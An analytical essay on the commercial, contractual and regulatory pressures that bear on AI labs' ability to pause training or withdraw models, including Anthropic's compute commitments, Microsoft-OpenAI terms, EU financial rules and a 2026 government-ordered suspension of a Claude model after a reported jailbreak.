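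Promises backed only by commercial pressure are also hard to enforce when that pressure fails. In October 2026, according to a listing in the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a developer complained that OpenAI would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027 "without required notice". Even if the complaint was justified, OpenAI's notice policy offers no compensation for a missed notice deadline.

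Secret contracts could change this comparison for the largest customers. A bank or software company might have negotiated guaranteed uptime, a full refund or a long transition period, and a lab facing many such clauses at once would have a large legal bill. But a clause like the government's refund would still allow the lab to withdraw the model if it paid the customer back.

### When labs cut off their partners

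Labs have used their freedom to stop serving customers for reasons that had little to do with the danger of a model. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, chief executive of the AI coding company Windsurf, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models. News outlets reported that OpenAI was close to buying Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned that Anthropic was short of computing power.

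Windsurf, an integrator whose users expected Claude, had only a few days to find a replacement. It bought some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another coding company, then bought it, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

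The terms of Windsurf's contract with Anthropic are not public. Anthropic's current standard terms bar customers from using its services to build a competing product and do not guarantee any capacity, so a company in Windsurf's position would have little to enforce. Other suppliers of Claude gave Windsurf more practical help than a legal claim could have. It is harder for a lab that sells through several clouds to cut off an integrator completely, unless the clouds cooperate.

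Anthropic already barred customers in China and other unsupported regions. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners from those regions, including any company more than 50% owned by them, directly or indirectly. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company could therefore lose access. Anthropic gave national security as its main reason. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualised revenue was then a little over $5 billion.

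Anthropic was willing to lose several per cent of its revenue for a policy it cared about, which is evidence that a lab can afford to offend paying customers. But the affected companies were poorly placed to resist because they were scattered, had no obvious claim under Anthropic's terms, and could expect little sympathy from the US government. Imposing such a policy on American hospitals and banks that brought in similar revenue would have been harder.

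In a lower-stakes case in April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate Claude plans through outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Users could still connect these tools to Claude if they paid by use, but the tools lost the pricing that had made them attractive. A lab can therefore hurt an integrator badly without cutting off its access to the model.

In all three cases the lab used its power over its partners for commercial or political ends. Windsurf's competitors could see how quickly they might lose access, which gave them a reason to press for longer notice or find a second supplier.

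### Rules that make banks plan for a lost supplier

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK expect banks to prepare for the loss of an important supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers digital services supplied on a continuing basis, a definition broad enough to include an AI model that a bank uses through an API. Its strictest requirements concern "critical or important" functions. A model could support such a function by screening payments for fraud, but not by tidying up meeting notes.

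Under Article 28 of DORA, a bank stays fully responsible for its legal duties even when it relies on an outside supplier. It must keep a register of its contracts for digital services. For a critical or important function, it must also have a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how it would move the work without disrupting its business. Before signing a contract, the bank must consider under Article 29 whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on that supplier elsewhere. A bank that buys Claude both through Bedrock and directly from Anthropic still depends on a single lab.

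For critical or important functions, Article 30 requires the contract to include precise performance targets, notice periods, rights of inspection and an adequate transition period during which the supplier continues the service while the bank moves off it. Anthropic's standard terms have no performance targets or transition period, so they would not be enough on their own. A bank that wanted Claude to screen payments would have to negotiate additional terms or buy from a seller that offered them.

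The transition period is the closest these rules come to requiring a lab to continue service. But it covers an orderly exit, and DORA does not require a supplier to keep a dangerous model running. If Anthropic suspended a model overnight, supervisors would ask the bank why its contingency plan had failed. The bank would have whatever claim against Anthropic its contract provided.

An exit plan helps in an overnight suspension only if it works at short notice. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised that customers may need to check data restrictions, validation procedures and their own promises to clients before they switch models. A bank that started those checks on the night of a withdrawal would not have a usable fallback in time.

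Bedrock's rules pose another risk to a bank that keeps an older model in reserve. Once AWS has scheduled a model for retirement, existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, so the bank could lose its fallback before needing it. Regular tests would preserve access and show whether the model still met the bank's needs.

DORA also allows direct European oversight of suppliers whose failure could have a systemic effect. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities published their first list of critical suppliers. The 19 companies included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which resell AI labs' products, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google Cloud is a sister company of Google DeepMind, but it was not listed because of DeepMind's models.

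Supervisors can use this regime to stop a service as well as to protect it. If a critical supplier fails to deal with risks the overseers have identified, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of the service until it does. Even if the banks wanted to keep using the model, the suspension would help anyone at the lab who wanted to fix it first.

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated supplier must test its resilience, report serious incidents to regulators and have a plan in case its services to banks end. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate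 the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

Outside finance, EU Regulation 2019/1150 gives few AI customers a right to notice. It protects businesses that reach consumers through online intermediaries, such as marketplaces and app stores. An intermediary must normally give 15 days' notice before changing its terms and 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending its whole service to a business. A lab that sells model access to a software company isn't an intermediary in this sense, though a lab that ran an app store inside its chatbot might be. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

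The regulation's 30-day rule does not apply when a legal duty requires faster action, when national law gives the intermediary an imperative reason to terminate, or when the business has repeatedly broken the terms. A lab that found a flaw in its own model, with no government order to act, might not qualify for any of these exceptions. But it could still suspend an app immediately if it gave its reasons at the time, and the 30-day rule would apply only if the lab later decided to end the relationship.

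## Cloud and compute agreements

Labs promise little to their customers but a great deal to their cloud partners. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Many of its customers can leave almost at once, but Anthropic can't leave its main contract with Amazon before 2036 unless Amazon breaks it.

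Most public detail about these agreements comes from company announcements and the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November, before listing its shares on 19 November. OpenAI has postponed its share sale and has not had to publish a comparable document.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's 2019 investment came with an agreement that OpenAI would run only on Azure. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. In January 2023 the companies extended the partnership and kept Azure as OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI therefore depended on its largest backer for the computing it needed to operate.

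The exclusivity then weakened in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let OpenAI buy elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. That summer OpenAI arranged to run services on Google's cloud, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Late in 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in a deal that allowed OpenAI to become a for-profit business, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure. In February 2026 OpenAI made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. The amendment of 27 April 2026 settled the matter in OpenAI's favour.

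| Term | Late 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales | Microsoft had exclusive access to OpenAI's models | OpenAI may sell all its services on any cloud; they ship first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or won't support them |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until the companies judged that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
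| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

If Microsoft refused to host a model it considered unsafe, the exception for products that Microsoft won't support would let OpenAI launch the model on another cloud. The refusal could still delay the release, since OpenAI would have to prepare the model elsewhere, but Microsoft could no longer expect to block it.

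The end of the AGI clause also removed a conflict of interest. Microsoft's exclusive access had depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. Both companies therefore had a large financial interest in how anyone described a new model's abilities, a judgement that safety frameworks also rely on. Under the April terms, OpenAI's description of a model's abilities does not affect what it owes Microsoft.

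Microsoft still earns money when OpenAI sells, so it has a reason to dislike a withdrawal. The cap may weaken that reason, because if OpenAI would reach it before 2030 anyway, a bad month only postpones Microsoft's income. Microsoft has more at stake in OpenAI's survival. It reported a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders for the last quarter of 2025, and Foley attributed 45% of it, or about $281 billion, to OpenAI. Microsoft would probably accept a few weeks of lost sales to avoid a disaster that ruined such a large customer.

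### Could Microsoft keep running a model that OpenAI withdrew?

Technically, Microsoft could probably keep offering an OpenAI model to Azure customers after OpenAI shut it down on its own API, because Microsoft runs the models on its own machines and publishes its own retirement dates for them. Microsoft's licence also lasts for a fixed term and covers both models and products, which suggests that Microsoft would not lose its rights whenever OpenAI changed its product list.

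Whether Microsoft could lawfully do so against OpenAI's wishes depends on the specific terms of the licence. It might cover every model OpenAI has delivered, or only those OpenAI still supports. It might also let OpenAI recall a model for safety reasons. Foley's account of the April terms mentions no recall right, but a short summary could easily omit one.

Microsoft's incentives would depend on why OpenAI withdrew the model. If OpenAI retired an old model to save money, Microsoft would have paying customers to please and little to fear from continuing to offer it. If OpenAI had warned that the model gave dangerous help in biology, Microsoft would be running it knowing the danger, and any victim's lawyers could use the warning in court. It would be more worrying if the two companies disagreed about the evidence, because Microsoft might then keep the model available in good faith, making OpenAI's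 withdrawal only partial.

The licence also strengthens Microsoft's position in disputes over OpenAI's leadership, including the one in November 2023, because Microsoft can keep selling OpenAI's existing technology during the turmoil. OpenAI is now allowed to sell through any cloud, so to withdraw a model completely it may have to persuade several companies to stop offering it.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

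Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. Its amended prospectus lists minimum spending with three clouds, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the details of each contract. The SpaceX figure is a maximum (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026), so Anthropic may end up paying much less.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | If Anthropic uses less or wants to leave |
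|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays any shortfall; it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or give up blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver |
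| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period ending in early 2027 |

These reported terms concern payment and delivery. None of them requires Anthropic to train a new model, release one by a certain date or keep one on sale, so a training pause would not break the contracts.

The Amazon agreement began in April 2026, when Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. In return, Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and could add up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages and expires thirty months after the share listing, as capefearadvisors found in Amazon's quarterly report.

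Credit under this facility is tied to milestones that measure how much computing capacity Amazon has delivered, so Anthropic could miss a model's release date without losing access to the credit. The facility might matter if Anthropic paused for so long that it asked Amazon to slow its deliveries, because slower deliveries could delay the loan.

Google's commitment rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The table of obligations leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's AI chips that Anthropic expects to buy between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. These would give cloud providers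 less power over Anthropic, though it would still have long leases to pay.

Estimates of the total rose as the filings became more complete. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion after the first version of the filing. The 2 November amendment gave $895.4 billion, and the 10 November amendment gave $900.9 billion. Of that last figure, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is spread over the years to 2045.

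About $213.8 billion of the total, nearly a quarter, may never come due, because either someone can terminate the arrangements or they depend on a supplier first obtaining finance, a site or official approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease for its facility. But Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional sum by September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so the conditions would give it little relief in a crisis next spring.

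Companies with no direct role in a lab's decisions can be affected by them. Some of Anthropic's suppliers borrow to buy chips and build data centres, and Anthropic warned investors that if suppliers can't get these loans, its capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A lender that heard of an open-ended training pause might wonder whether Anthropic would still want a planned data centre in 2029. It could then charge the supplier more or refuse the loan. This would reduce Anthropic's future capacity even if no cloud partner had threatened to do so.

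### SpaceX and the ninety-day clause

The SpaceX contract is the most flexible large contract and also the most exposed to hold-up. Under the original terms of May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, subject to the 90-day clause (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had asked for the short term.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. The fee rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the earliest exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May. The filing of 10 November repeated these terms, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议*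 (2026).

In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if computing power became scarce, SpaceX could use the clause to cancel the contract and offer a new one at two or three times the rate, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, because SpaceX would lose revenue if computing power became plentiful and cheap. At three times the full rate, the fee would be $9.3 billion a month, far more than Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

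Musk is right that SpaceX would suffer too. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. While the shortage lasts, Anthropic would find it harder to replace its supplier than SpaceX would to replace its customer.

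The clause offers the quickest saving to a lab that wants to pause. If Anthropic had decided at the start of December 2026 to leave both agreements as soon as it could, it would still have owed about four months' fees on one and six on the other. The total would have been between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the monthly fee divides between the two agreements. After that, Anthropic would no longer have had to pay its largest monthly bill.

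SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. If Anthropic stopped training because it thought frontier models were becoming dangerous, and gave up its SpaceX machines to save money, a competing lab might train on them instead. Anthropic would have to decide whether keeping the machines, either idle or to serve customers, was worth $3.1 billion a month.

### Revenue, votes and the decision to slow down

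Sales through Amazon and Google made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, up from 11% in 2023, according to a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026 (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the cloud provider's share as a marketing cost. Reuters estimated that share at about 16 cents of each dollar, or $351 million in 2025.

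Cloud providers also collect much of what customers owe Anthropic. At the end of 2025, 60% of the $909 million owed was due to arrive through Amazon and Google. Both companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which Anthropic said could influence how they allocate computing power and which products they promote. Either could therefore punish Anthropic for an unwelcome withdrawal without breaching its contract. Its salespeople could recommend another lab's model, or its managers could offer the next spare data centre to someone else, and Anthropic would find it hard to prove the motive.

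Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of its large customers had no long-term contract. To change this, Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that commit to several years of minimum spending. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, Kahn reported, which would cover only 15% of the computing and lease payments due in the 12 months from October.

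Longer contracts would help Anthropic survive a pause, but customers may want something in return. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned investors that the dispute could make customers delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. A bank that commits to three years of spending might well ask for a continuity obligation, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to withdraw service later.

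Strategic partners can't use their Class N shares to force a decision because the shares carry no votes. The shares generally turn into voting stock when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus, but the founders' company could still outvote that buyer on most matters. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees acting together could also overrule the trust. A cloud partner would need to persuade the founders or the trustees.

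Those with the power to slow AI development have given little sign that they would do so on their own. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will go further in pacing its development only if the rest of the industry does the same. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. This reluctance comes mainly from competition between labs, so better contracts with Amazon or Google would not remove it.

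The question may soon become urgent. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in the 2 November amendment that its models "may imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from the newsletter itbb, asks who at a newly public company keeps the authority to stop building the next model, and whether outsiders would notice if they used it. The accounts suggest outsiders might not notice for some time.

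### A month without training and a month without products

Early reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. The amended prospectus gives $16.96 billion, or $5.65 billion a month. On either figure, the original SpaceX fee of $1.25 billion a month was about 22% of monthly revenue, and a 90-day notice period would have cost $3.75 billion. At the new full rate, the fee is about 55% of monthly revenue, and the notice period would cost $9.3 billion.

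A rough monthly budget shows how differently the two kinds of stop would affect Anthropic. The $70.7 billion of payments due in the year from October 2026 averages $5.9 billion a month. Operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for computing and infrastructure and $2.0 billion for a donation programme that used no cash. The remaining $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, was for staff, marketing and everything else. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The table assumes revenue otherwise stays at its third-quarter level.

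| Billions of dollars | Ordinary month | Month without training | Month without products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Computing purchases and leases | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Other costs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Cash used | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Share of reserves used | 1.6% | 1.6% | 5.9% |

The first two columns are the same because a training pause does not reduce sales or bills in the month it happens. Anthropic does lose the work the machines would have done. Its whole computing bill was $3.3 billion a month at the third-quarter rate, so the waste could not exceed that even if every machine were idle, including those that serve customers.

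The actual waste would be smaller if Anthropic used the training machines for other work. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Machines freed by a pause could replace some of that capacity, although chips and software set up for training don't always suit other work. After the SpaceX notice periods ended, a pause might even save money for a while.

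With no products on sale, Anthropic would use $7.8 billion of its reserves in a month. It would save perhaps $0.4 billion in payments to the clouds that resell its models, and some other costs, such as staff pay in shares, may not use cash. Even without those savings, the reserves would last about 17 months. A real withdrawal would be far less drastic, because it would normally remove one or two models and leave the others on sale. If customers moved 70% of their spending to a fallback model, withdrawing everything else for a month would cost about $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of the reserves.

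From October 2027 to the end of 2030, however, Anthropic's commitments average about $9.8 billion a month, which is 73% more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. If a long pause kept revenue at the third-quarter level and other costs didn't rise, the reserves would run out in the spring of 2029. November's share sale should postpone that date by up to about a year, depending on how much of the $81.3 billion went to Anthropic rather than to existing shareholders who sold. Any conditional commitments that lapsed would postpone it further.

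Revenue probably wouldn't hold steady either, because customers would leave if a rival released a much better model during the pause. If Anthropic lost one-twelfth of its revenue for a year, it would lose as much in sales as if it had no products for a month. A two-week pause probably wouldn't do that much damage, but a six-month pause easily could unless other labs paused too. This helps explain why Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

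### How fixed bills and large reserves affect the choice

Fixed computing bills make shutting down more expensive for a lab, because it still owes them when its sales stop. Anthropic, for example, will owe Amazon the same minimum whether or not it sells anything. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. If it paid only for the computing it used, shutting everything down would save those 58 cents, and each dollar of lost sales would cost it 42 cents. With fixed bills, it loses the whole dollar.

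In the earlier worked example, this more than doubles the lab's cost of suspending, so the lab would have to believe harm was more than twice as likely before it stopped. It also makes extra sales more attractive, because the lab can serve another customer on idle machines it has already paid for at almost no added cost. A manager who proposes turning that customer away must explain why the machines are idle.

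The other danger is running out of money. A lab with Anthropic's expenses but only $10 billion in reserve could survive without sales for about 39 days. If it withdrew a model, its directors would spend the second week talking to lenders, and any partner willing to advance cash could make restoring the model a condition. Anthropic, with its larger reserves, could spend the same two weeks studying the flaw. Large reserves don't reduce the loss from a withdrawal, but they give a lab time to decide without pressure from creditors.

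Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its computing purchases around a slow-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected. This also leaves room for a pause, provided the company doesn't spend the margin on more capacity when growth is faster. Using several suppliers also helps. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought it gave Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has, though he was discussing construction delays, not a deliberate stop.

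Public shareholders may add pressure that the cash figures don't reflect. CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, against an offer price of $83, and had fallen to about $95 by the afternoon. At that price the company was worth more than $1.6 trillion. A one per cent fall would take $16 billion from its shareholders, nearly three times the sales it would lose in a month without products. Investors who had paid for rapid growth might push the price down by more than one per cent in response to even a short training pause. Founders and employees who own shares would share the loss, but the trustees have no financial stake.

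## Withdrawing or changing a model in use

When US officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, the company kept the model running until the government forced it to stop, though it could easily have afforded to take one model offline for a few weeks. A business partner had raised the alarm that led to the shutdown, and customers then campaigned for the model's return.

### From release to shutdown

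Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that wanted to find and repair security flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and officials had not objected.

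Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models.

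Amazon may have been responding to a government request. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios reported five or more besides Amazon, while GeekWire counted Amazon among the five. Neither named the others, so they could have been worried customers, Anthropic's competitors or both.

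On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Dario Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without government approval, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

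The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, so a lab can evidently withdraw a model worldwide in an evening if it has to.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Lutnick most likely relied on a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic complied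 with it.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a frequent critic of Anthropic, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. White House officials also described the controls as a last resort. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

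Officials had some grounds for caution. Anthropic had called the hacking skills of Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 had those same skills, restricted by safeguards. Nobody could be sure on Thursday night how much else the jailbreak might unlock. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

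Trust was already low, partly because of an earlier dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude. The administration had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

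Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that other public models could find the same weaknesses in software without a jailbreak. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and Anthropic later found that all eight of the other models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, said the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information was far from dangerous.

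Anthropic and the government were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had exposed, and by that measure the flaw was small. The government was more concerned with what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, so any hole in them was a warning. An official told Axios that other labs' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable.

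### Did customers hold Anthropic back?

In its statement, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. The sentence contains two arguments, and only the first is about customers' needs. Withdrawing a model disrupts more people when it has many users. A withdrawal also does less good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

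The second argument can be decisive by itself. The earlier invented example put the cost of suspending a model at $0.8 billion and the possible harm at $20 billion, which gave society a threshold of 4%. Suppose now that other models would give attackers 90% of the same help. Suspension would prevent only a tenth of the expected harm, and the threshold would rise tenfold:

0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 20) = 40%

If Anthropic was right about the flaw, it had a good reason to refuse even if hardly anyone used the model, so its refusal is weak evidence that customers constrained it. It had only hours to decide, and most customers would not have known there was anything to object to. The evidence would be much stronger if a lab admitted a serious flaw but kept the model running and cited its customers as the reason.

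The figure of hundreds of millions also overstates how much anyone relied on Fable 5, because it counts everyone who could use the model. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days. A few customers may have been testing it for important work, but hardly any could have rebuilt their business around it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would do more damage and probably provoke more resistance.

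Anthropic refused the request that affected everybody, but it was more willing to lose a single customer's business. Several weeks before the shutdown, the government asked it to end a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly did. The two requests differed in more than the number of people affected, since Mythos was already restricted and the government's concern was about one organisation.

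Having a good fallback model did not make Anthropic stop sooner, contrary to what the theory of dependence would predict. Customers could use Opus 4.8, which was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for a fortnight and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. Reporters have not said whether anyone proposed this during Friday's calls. This would have disrupted customers much less than a full shutdown, but it might not have satisfied officials who doubted that the classifiers could recognise cybersecurity requests.

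### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and had a lot to lose from a scandal there. It also had something to lose from a shutdown, since the order took a new product away from Bedrock's customers. Some Amazon engineers joked that their employer had "snitched", while others regretted that they had never got to use Fable 5.

There are no reports that Amazon threatened to withhold chips or remove Claude from Bedrock, and its contracts would have made withholding chips difficult. Jassy needed neither threat, because he passed a finding to officials who could compel Anthropic to act, and they did. Emerson's equations compare what two sides need from each other, so they leave out this kind of influence. A lab that owed a cloud partner nothing and bought its chips elsewhere could still face a shutdown if the partner's researchers found a flaw and its chief executive could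 reach the Treasury secretary.

Amazon fits the theory's account of when a partner will press a lab to stop. Its cloud runs software that hackers attack, and it could keep selling other labs' models through Bedrock. But neither fact is known to have motivated Jassy, and it is unclear whether he expected export controls. He had also raised concerns about the whole industry. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. Its spokesperson said only that governments often sought its counsel on security risks. On this evidence, Amazon reported a danger, and officials demanded that Anthropic stop.

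A lab benefits when partners with skilled researchers test its models, since they may find flaws that its own staff have missed or underrated. But in June, Anthropic had little control over who else heard about a partner's finding, or how alarmed they would be.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

GitHub, a software company owned by Microsoft, added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on the day the model was released. Copilot lets customers choose among models from several labs. On 12 June GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot, apologised, and told users that the other Claude models still worked. The damage was limited because Fable 5 was optional. GitHub was introducing it gradually, and a business could use it only if an administrator had switched it on.

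Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. The group, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the industry was racing to fix security flaws before attackers exploited them.

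The letter's two main claims are in tension. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed the White House. If so, defenders could have used those models too, at least for that task. The loss would have been greater for organisations with access to Mythos 5, which Stamos considered capable of fully autonomous attacks that Fable 5 could not carry out. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official who now advises companies, told Bloomberg Government that the restriction reduced the limited time companies had to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. She also warned that teams with foreign engineers might turn to less visible workarounds.

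Customers directed their anger at the government because the order was compulsory. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 by choice, the same executives might have written to Amodei, and some would have wanted compensation. The letter had more than 40 signatures within two days, which gives an idea of how quickly professional users can organise against a withdrawal. It isn't evidence of whether a lab would have given in to them.

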